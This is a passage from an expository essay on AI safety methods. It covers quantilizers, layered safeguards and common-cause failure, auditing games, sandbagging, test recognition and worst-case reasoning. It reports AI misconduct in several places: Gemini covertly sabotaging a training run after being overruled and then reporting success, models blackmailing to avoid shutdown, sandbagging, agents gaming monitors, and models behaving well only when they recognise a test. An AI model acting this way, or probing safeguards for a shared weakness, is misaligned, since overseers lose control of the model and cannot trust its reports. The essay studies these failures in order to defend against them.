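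A budget of 10 corresponds to making a conversation about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent probably stayed close to the imitator while moving much further from the people being imitated. Their theory suggests that the gap is widest in unprecedented situations. A careful imitator has too little evidence of what people would do there, so it gives some probability to simple actions they would never take, and the agent can raise that probability. More training data helps extremely slowly. If programmers would never delete the tests but their imitator gives deletion a one in 1,000 chance in a new situation, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may delete them 10% of the time.

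Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It considers every sufficiently plausible account of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability found in any of them. If programmers never delete tests in one account, the imitator gives deleting tests a probability of zero. When the accounts disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. With high probability, a limit based on this imitator is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrators themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of it. There is also no standard way to train a quantilizer, and one participant in a comment thread at the research group Forethought described this as an open problem.

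### The price of the limit

A quantilizer limits the probability of rare good outcomes as strictly as that of rare bad ones. Suppose only one trusted patch in 100,000 repairs a difficult fault. With $q = 0.01$, the agent submits a real repair at most once in 1,000 attempts. To find one reliably, it would need a $q$ of about one in 100,000, which would raise the bound on a one-in-a-million catastrophe to 10% per action.

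Quantilizing is therefore most attractive for tasks where the best 1% of trusted people's attempts would be good enough. It is much less useful to a developer who wants an AI to do what no person could, which is where the worst surprises should occur if the unknown-unknowns argument is right. That developer's competitors may also search harder, and they have no mathematical reason to stop at the same $q$.

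## Redundant safeguards and shared causes of failure

Suppose a coding agent finds a new way to send a company's source code to an outside server. The designers didn't anticipate this method, so the monitor that reads the agent's commands doesn't block it. But the code stays where it is because the machine has no internet connection. Whoever disconnected the machine didn't have to foresee the method, because they only needed to know that sending the code out would require a connection.

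Redundancy, which engineers also call defence in depth, means having several safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent the harm. A later layer can protect against causes missing from the designers' list because it blocks the harm whatever the cause. It adds less protection if it tends to fail at the same time as the others.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 0.1%.

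Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from one shared cause, which defeats all three layers 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each layer misses about 5.3% for reasons of its own, which brings its total back to 10%. The share that gets through is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.05.$$

That is 5%, 50 times the first figure, although each layer looks as good as before when tested alone. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

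More generally, if the shared cause has probability $c$ and each layer otherwise misses a fraction $q$, $n$ layers let through $c + (1-c)q^n$. Adding layers of the same kind shrinks only the second term, so ten of them would still let through 5%. A fourth layer that missed half of everything for unrelated reasons would cut the total to 2.5%. A mediocre safeguard with different weaknesses can therefore help more than another good one with the same weakness.

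### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption directly. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the answer that most of them give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports new interest in it, because language models can now write many versions cheaply. With three versions, the method works as long as no two are wrong on the same input.

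Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, suspected that people make the same mistakes on hard problems even when they work separately. They pointed out that physical redundancy has the same weakness, citing an aircraft that had recently crashed because one mode of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system.

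Knight and Leveson gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, an earlier version of which had been through several million tests.

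Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, there would have been only about 126 shared failures.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, because those in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

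Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson later reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single version failed on average in 0.07% of cases and a three-version system in 0.004%, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

They wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students had attacked the experiment for nearly five years. The critics said that the students in the experiment had followed no proper development process, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the task was too small to allow much variety. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, the critics found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

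Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but never tested whether the programs failed at the same time, which is what matters when programs vote. The team's 64-page specification also dictated algorithms and data structures, so in their view the six programs had nearly the same design from the start. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA-led study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* supports it. According to their reply, that study used 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's, included one of the critics on its team, and also found that failures were not independent. Its three-version systems failed about 30 times less often than single programs.

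Both results concern small programs, and Knight and Leveson warned that theirs might not apply to other programs. They objected to relying on several versions for extremely high reliability, but not to using several versions. For AI safeguards, the main lesson is that developing them separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. If one language model writes all the versions, its training is an obvious possible cause of shared failures.

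### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked the same question about methods for making AI systems safe. They took seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged from the literature which conditions threaten which techniques. The conditions are:

- developers who can't or won't pay the extra cost of safety
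- extreme or sudden capability gains
- a strong tendency to deceive that emerges early in training
- collusion between AI systems
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely
- tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do
- alignment training whose lessons carry over to new situations in dangerous ways

| Technique | Basic idea | Conditions that threaten it |
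|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | people rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | a model does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| AI debate | two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
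| Representation engineering | researchers adjust a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | a system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |

The counts follow Dung and Mai's table. In their text, they judge the last two techniques more harshly, writing that iterated amplification may also be open to deception and collusion, and that capability gains do threaten Scientist AI.

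The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. A developer who used all three would still have no protection against those five. Adding representation engineering would leave two unprotected, early deception and dangerous generalization. Adding debate would leave only dangerous generalization, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining debate with representation engineering, though they know of no highly capable general system trained by debate. Scientist AI looks good in theory, but they expect it to be much less capable than competing systems for the foreseeable future, so companies have little reason to build it.

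The table can't supply a value for $c$, because a condition counts against a technique if it creates a "non-negligible" chance of failure, which could mean 2% or 90%. Dung and Mai call the whole analysis exploratory, but they also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that suggests different techniques can share a failure. Training on human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training together failed to remove a hidden behaviour that the researchers had planted in a model.

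Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they think are promising additional layers because they work so differently from the others. Developers now rely heavily on combining different kinds of safeguards.

### Layers in practice and the safety case

The nuclear industry has long combined safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the US nuclear regulator's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon", and recommends the same for AI. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes complementary layers as typical practice among developers.

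Layered safeguards have caught failures that nobody had listed. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that misbehaved in ways its pre-release evaluations had not captured. The company noticed because it had first given the model to a limited group of its own staff, a precaution that didn't require anyone to guess what would go wrong. It paused access while it built new evaluations and better monitoring.

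In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, the barriers around the agents failed and the harm reached another company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that isolation alone can't be trusted to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. At each stage, it assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient.

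Other industries justify such judgements with safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough, meaning that its risk is not unacceptable. This is less demanding than the worst-case standard, because developers can concede in a safety case that loopholes exist and argue that they are rare or that something else would contain them.

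In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The proposed safeguards fall under alignment training, containment and monitoring, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

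That difficulty is especially serious for layered safeguards. A safety case that multiplies three miss rates needs evidence for each rate and evidence that the misses are unrelated. Even if a developer has both kinds of evidence for this year's model, a new skill in next year's model could weaken two layers at once.

### First line or second line

Yudkowsky accepts layered safeguards but wants a safe design to come first. In Arbital's article on the omnipotence test, he tells designers to assume that every external precaution will fail, and to build an AI that does no harm even then. They should then add barriers in case the design fails. His underlying rule is that nobody should build a computation that tries to hurt people and then try to stop it.

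He has a good reason for this order. Enough attempts can get past several layers, just as they can get past a single monitor, and an AI trying to get through could also look for a weakness that all the layers share. Its aim would then be a common cause of their failures, so multiplying their miss rates would no longer describe the risk. Designing an AI that doesn't seek harm adds a layer of protection and also makes it more plausible that the other layers fail independently.

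Dung and Mai think it is a mistake to rely on any such design. They call the search for one extremely dependable technique the "unitary model" of AI safety, and argue that a single technique probably can't reach the reliability that catastrophic risks demand, because fallible people write the safety code and the hardware it runs on can break. The International AI Safety Report 2025, which they quote, found that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. They propose combining imperfect methods instead. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

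Both views recommend a good design with barriers around it, so they are compatible as engineering advice. They differ over what to do when there is little reason to trust any design, which is the present situation by OpenAI's own account of training. Dung and Mai's approach at least gives developers something to improve now, but developers can't promise a risk of failure anywhere near one in ten billion without knowing how often the layers fail together.

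### Shared causes that nobody has listed

Engineers look for common causes of failure and remove them where they can. The fault report is an obvious one for the coding agent. If the hidden tests, the monitor's instructions and the human reviewer all rely on a report that describes the wrong behaviour, the wrong repair will pass all three checks. A designer who notices this can have someone check the report against what users wanted.

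But the list of shared causes can be incomplete, just like the list of failures. Layers protect against many unlisted failures as long as no unlisted cause defeats all the layers. An unknown shared cause is a more serious unknown unknown than most because it removes the protection against the others.

Comparing safeguards may not reveal a shared cause of failure. In their reply, Knight and Leveson recall being puzzled by programs that failed together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the code. They eventually traced the connection to what the programs were computing for particular inputs. Two safeguards with different designs and builders could likewise both fail in the same unusual situation.

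Testing all the layers together is more promising, because testers can count every failure that occurs, even if nobody can name the cause. If the layers really let through 5% of attempts, about 60 joint attempts have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure, so it takes few tests to discover that the 0.1% figure is wrong. Joint testing doesn't work for the tiny failure rates required when a failure could be catastrophic. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at very high reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

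A joint test of safeguards also needs a way to recognise failures, and that method can fail for the same reason as the safeguards. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 27 programs and the one they used as the standard might contain the same undetected fault, though they thought this very unlikely. If such a fault existed, their experiment recorded the wrong answers it produced as correct.

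## Stress-testing and repair after failure

Stress-testing means deliberately searching for failures, before or during use, and then repairing them. Testers can start with an incomplete list of possible failures, as long as they can recognise a failure and find it before it does serious harm. Poolside's engineers, for example, apparently did not foresee that their coding agent would download a fresh copy of Django to look for the answer, but they recognised the trick when they saw it.

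### The case for looking

If a hard search reaches loopholes that chance would miss, as premise 2 holds, testers can run that search first. If an agent misbehaves in one ordinary job in 100,000, the rule of three implies that testers must sample about 300,000 ordinary jobs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If they can build situations in which the agent misbehaves one time in 20, they need only about 60. Testers can build such situations without knowing what the agent will do, as long as they know what tends to bring out bad behaviour, such as an impossible task or a threat of shutdown. They can also restart the agent from the same point, run hundreds of copies, and read its reasoning.

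Finding a failure is more useful if it leads to other failures of the same class. The full cycle therefore has four steps: testers search for a failure, work out the general weakness behind it, repair that weakness, and test the result on cases that weren't used to make the repair. After the Django download, developers could simply block GitHub, but the general weakness is that the agent will look for the reference repair wherever a copy exists. To address that, they might cut off the network, then ask a colleague to hide a copy somewhere they haven't considered, perhaps among the installed packages. If the agent uses it, they have fixed only one instance of the weakness. KataGo's developer had this problem when the program learned to resist the attacks in its training but then lost to new variants of them.

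How well an experiment supports this approach depends on what the testers knew. If experimenters plant a failure and keep it secret from the testers, they can measure how often a search succeeds, because they know what there is to find. If no failure was planted, a search may turn up something unexpected, but nobody can count what it missed. If everyone knows from the start what the failure is, the experiment tests the repair rather than the search.

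### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it. Marks and colleagues proposed the format in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Research teams investigated a model that had learned to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and nobody told them what the goal was.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could play it repeatedly, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. A single agent found the planted goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop them. Another agent, which searched broadly for worrying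 behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

For *AuditBench*, a larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent could submit ten guesses about a model's behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text.

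That average combines very different results, depending on how the models learned the behaviour. Some had learned it from documents that described it, and on these the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared after the stronger version of the training against confession. A tendency that arises by accident in ordinary training may resemble neither group, so 58% is a poor guide to how often auditors would find one.

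Different searches also found different behaviours. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses an AI agent to act out scenarios with the model under test. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of Petri's conversations, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It identified excessive deference to users more often than with chat alone (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but identified a planted concern for animal welfare less often (37 runs, down from 60). The researchers attribute Petri's weakness to its standard starting instructions, which cover a fairly narrow set of situations. Anthropic (2025) tried the tool with 111 such instructions before releasing it, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios. Testers can use Petri without a list of failures, but they still need a list of situations in which failures might appear, and that list can also be incomplete.

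An auditing game is harder when some of the models are innocent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three innocent models in a test for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during an evaluation. Two other models were sandbagging. The testers knew what kind of failure to look for, but not which models had it. The experimenters also gave models habits meant to mislead the testers, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified only one of the five models correctly, because they flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

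The testers had more success repairing sandbagging models than detecting them. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. However, the answer had to come from a task on which the model was underperforming, so a developer would need to know which tasks those were. Taylor and colleagues tried more detection methods after learning which models were sandbagging. Some looked promising, but they warn that this is not strong evidence that the testers could have won with those methods.

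Testers do better against a model that makes no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs, which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and cleared two innocent models.

Auditing games show that testers can find failures they had not named in advance, although they do so unreliably when a model hides them. But the "seven out of ten" success rate covers only behaviours that a researcher thought of and knew how to train into a model. Nobody can plant a failure that no one has thought of, and the unknown-unknowns argument is mainly about such failures.

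### Searching when nobody has planted anything

In 2025 experiments, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later reported substantial progress on those particular tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for failures. They devised workplace scenarios in which an agent's failure would do harm, simulated them with Petri, and read the transcripts. They found four further failures: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened next, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

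In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project that was about to remove some of a model's internal representations. The message history showed that Gemini had objected and that the project leader had overruled it. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the training run would alert the team, so it put a file of zeros where the training program looked for its data. The training run finished normally and removed nothing. Gemini reported success and admitted the substitution only when the project leader asked about changes missing from its summary. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs of the scenario, 11 of them covertly. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, in one of 20 runs.

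This is good evidence that a new search can find failures after developers have fixed the earlier ones. It doesn't show that Gemini is generally the worst of these models, because Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini. The type of failure wasn't new either. Researchers had worried for years that an agent might sabotage its assigned work, and that worry led the team to imagine a research laboratory.

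A method from OpenAI depends less on anyone's imagination because real users supply the test situations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated auditor then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimate how common the known kinds will be.

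GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a failure that OpenAI had no category for and that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". An audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release, but they established this when they already knew about the behaviour, which was also fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they predicted in advance that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate above roughly three in 100,000, and their audit after release found none.

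Their forecasts for known misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five, but some were much further off. They expected calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but it occurred in 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix. Rare failures are harder to forecast, because one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with a tool that earlier models lacked, so premise 3 applies to this method too.

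### Repairing failures with names

Repair is easier to automate when developers can measure the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten failures named in advance. These included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about half an hour at a time, and saw the scores on three to five benchmarks. An agent had to describe its method before seeing any result, so it couldn't adjust the explanation afterwards.

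The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

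They also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the leading method did better than no training. In a separate trial, agents optimised only one benchmark, and the improvement didn't carry over. A repair therefore seems more likely to work on a whole class of failure if developers design it against several different instances.

But the hidden benchmarks covered only new instances of the named failures. An agent working on deception, for example, faced a final test on unfamiliar deception. Researchers could learn about unnamed failures by repairing nine of the ten and then measuring the one they left out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark the agents have nothing to optimise. Another version of their paper states this limit in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The same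 limit applies to A3 (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an earlier repair agent that reduced named problems such as sycophancy and political bias.

Automated researchers can also game their objective. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the ten-failure study as cheating. In most cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, and in a few it had disguised forbidden training data. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them, and that AI researchers with the same training may share the same errors. If so, automating the whole cycle of testing and repair could quickly remove visible failures but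 leave those the automated testers can't detect.

### Models that recognise a test

Stress-testing finds no failures if a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of their own. They named the failures in advance, such as falsifying logs or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and this affected how often it misbehaved.

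OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), traced the habit through o3's training. While the model was learning to solve hard problems, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it reasoned that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI calls the broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario "metagaming". Later training didn't eliminate metagaming, which fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs on an impossible coding task by release.

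Repairs can be hard to interpret. In the log-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

Realistic tests are harder for a model to detect. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional evaluations as tests, largely from clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. These figures measure what the model can detect when asked, and it may not make that judgement unprompted. Still, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed metagaming in 62–76% of alignment tests and only 0.12% of real conversations, which is a strong reason to prefer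 the simulation for estimating everyday behaviour.

### Learning from deployment

Deployment is a larger stress test than any laboratory can run. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use language models every day, in situations that never appeared in the training data and often with new tools. They compare the patching of successive GPT models to the way cars, planes and electricity became safer through use. Each release also tests the latest repairs on cases the developers never saw.

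One reply is that a patch may hide a tendency without removing it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, say that a model's assurances of friendliness are weak evidence because its developers trained it until it gave those assurances. OpenAI describes how patching could make this worse. A model might have two bad habits, one that it shows openly and one that it shows only when it expects nobody to check. If developers turn every incident they catch into a test and train until the model passes, they remove the open habit and leave the hidden one, while reported incidents fall to zero. OpenAI has not shown that this has happened, but the risk means that a falling incident count can't settle whether the patches worked.

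Models recognising tests is a less serious problem here than in the laboratory, because most of the evidence comes from people with real tasks, and models seldom reason about oversight when talking to them. But a model could still behave well only where it expects monitoring.

Patching also works only if people notice the failure and survive it. Calculator hacking met both conditions. To prevent an irreversible failure, developers would have to learn from milder failures of the same class, and how much those can teach is disputed. The record since GPT-1 is therefore strong evidence about frequent, visible and tolerable failures, but weak evidence about a failure that would leave no chance for repair.

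### A checklist for informative stress tests

A stress test provides better evidence about failures that nobody has named if it meets these conditions:

- The testers don't know what the failure is, which models have it, or whether there is one at all. Some models should be innocent, since a team that flags everything will never miss a failure.
- Several independent people choose the planted failures and train them into the models in different ways, so that the success rate doesn't reflect one person's imagination or one training method.
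- The developers hold back at least one whole class of failure, as well as new instances of the classes they repair.
- The testers write down what they expect before they look, as for a better catalog of exploits, and record every finding before anyone starts a repair.
- The report includes unsuccessful searches, the number of runs and guesses, and the models against which testers refined each scenario.
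- Someone measures how often the model recognises the test and compares its behaviour with real use.
- Some tests stay out of training permanently, including tests based on incidents from deployment.
- After the repair, a new team searches again with at least as much effort and different tools. A repeat of the original tests can show only that the known failure has stopped appearing there.

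## When ignorance justifies the strictest standard

However well a team tests and repairs a system, it will probably miss some ways the system could fail. The same is true of bridges, vaccines and payroll software, yet nobody rejects these just because they could conceivably fail. Unknown failures alone therefore don't justify the worst-case standard for AI.

### Expecting the worst and preparing for it

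Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives six reasons for assuming that something will go as badly as it could. It ends with a suggestion from Mary Phuong, who had commented on the essay, to separate the question of when people should believe that things really will go badly from the question of when they should focus their efforts on the cases in which things go badly. Phuong puts being optimized against under belief, along with anything else that makes a bad outcome likely. The other reasons can be sorted in the same way. For all but one of the reasons, Shlegeris suggests how to answer someone who calls a scenario far-fetched.

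| Reason for assuming the worst | Concerns | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | belief | The action is odd, but a powerful search is selecting for actions like it |
| Most of the available options are bad | belief | It isn't far-fetched, so let's discuss how common bad options are |
| People tend to be too optimistic about their plans | belief | (none given) |
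| You want a solution that works in every situation | effort | Perhaps, but a solution to the hard case will also work in easier ones |
| Your work matters most if things are worse than you expect | effort | Agreed, but that is where work does the most good |
| Many unlikely things could each ruin the outcome | effort | Agreed, but it is still worth preventing each of them |

A cryptographer designing a way to send private messages assumes that an eavesdropper intercepts every one. This assumption is usually false, but a method that works under it also works when nobody is listening.

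A project that halves the odds of disaster reduces its probability most when the outcome is uncertain. A 50% chance of disaster falls to 33%, but a 1% chance falls only to about 0.5%, and a 99% chance only to about 98%. Someone who considers disaster unlikely should therefore prepare for a world that is worse than expected, and someone who considers it nearly certain should prepare for a better one. In Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to his dialogue on ordinary paranoia, a security expert sees little point in advising a careless company, because her advice might lower its odds of failure from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1 and it would almost certainly still fail.

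Wentworth's version of the unknown-unknowns argument is about what to believe, since he holds that a solution that isn't robust is certain to fail. Christiano's research method is mostly about where to put effort, since he tests proposals against stories of failure that he doesn't have to believe. Reasons for directing effort can justify a strict standard for choosing which ideas to study, but they can't show that a company should refuse to use a system with a loophole, because that depends on how likely the loophole is to matter.

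Unlisted failures can change how risky we should think an AI is if their combined probability is high enough. Shlegeris mentions that a terrorist could join the people who label an AI's training data and poison the data. He thinks this is unlikely, but suspects there are about 100 other scenarios that are just as plausible. If each of 100 independent scenarios had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 10%. At 0.001% each, it would be about 0.1%. We can't tell which of these figures is closer just from knowing that more scenarios exist than anyone has listed.

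### Rejecting good proposals to avoid bad ones

When researchers don't know whether an alignment proposal will work, they can decide how strictly to judge it by comparing the harm from wrongly accepting it with the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, assumes that almost all outcomes of building artificial general intelligence are close to either total success or existential catastrophe. On that assumption, accepting a proposal that fails leads to catastrophe, while rejecting one that would have worked only delays the benefits, which Worley considers a comparatively small loss. Worley therefore argues that researchers should risk rejecting a good proposal rather than accepting a bad one, and should choose whatever assumptions make wrongly accepting one least likely.

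Suppose that a proposal works with probability $p$, that wrongly accepting it costs $L_c$, and that wrongly rejecting it costs $L_d$. Accepting it is better on average when $(1-p)L_c < pL_d$, which means

$$p > \frac{L_c}{L_c + L_d}.$$

If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the delay, the proposal needs about a 91% chance of working. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the proposal needs 99.9%. The required chance reaches 100% only if the catastrophe is infinitely worse than the delay. Worley's argument therefore supports a very demanding standard, but not quite the worst-case standard, which would rule out any proposal with a loophole, even one with a 99.9999% chance of working.

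Its premise about outcomes is also open to dispute. If many failures were moderate and repairable, wrongly accepting a proposal would do much less harm on average, and the standard for accepting one would be much lower.

The preference also holds only when other things are equal, because a rule for avoiding bad proposals is of little use if it leaves only proposals that are unlikely to work. Worley's second example illustrates this. Worley asks whether researchers should assume that a future AI will have a mind. Assuming that it won't is the cautious choice, because methods that work on an AI's algorithm and behaviour don't need it to have one. But Worley expects such methods to fail, because optimizing for the appearance of alignment makes that appearance diverge from actual alignment. Worley therefore recommends the riskier assumption that the AI will have a mind.

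### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A developer might answer that analysis has put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is sound. If $C$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the analysis is sound, the full probability is

$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

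Suppose that the developer is 99% confident in the analysis and thinks there would be a 1% risk of catastrophe if it were wrong. Then

$$P(C) = 0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0001,$$

or about one in 10,000. That is 100 times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the analysis until it gives one in a billion would hardly change the total. Raising confidence in it from 99% to 99.9% would cut the total to about one in 90,000.

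A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, which put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis relied on an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

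The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, when nobody would be around to observe a world in which they had destroyed it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this flaw after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore still reach a correct, reassuring conclusion, which makes $P(C \mid \neg A)$ the hardest term to estimate.

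Search makes a high value for that term more plausible. A mistake in the argument that a coding agent can't leave its test environment matters much more if the agent is looking for a way out.

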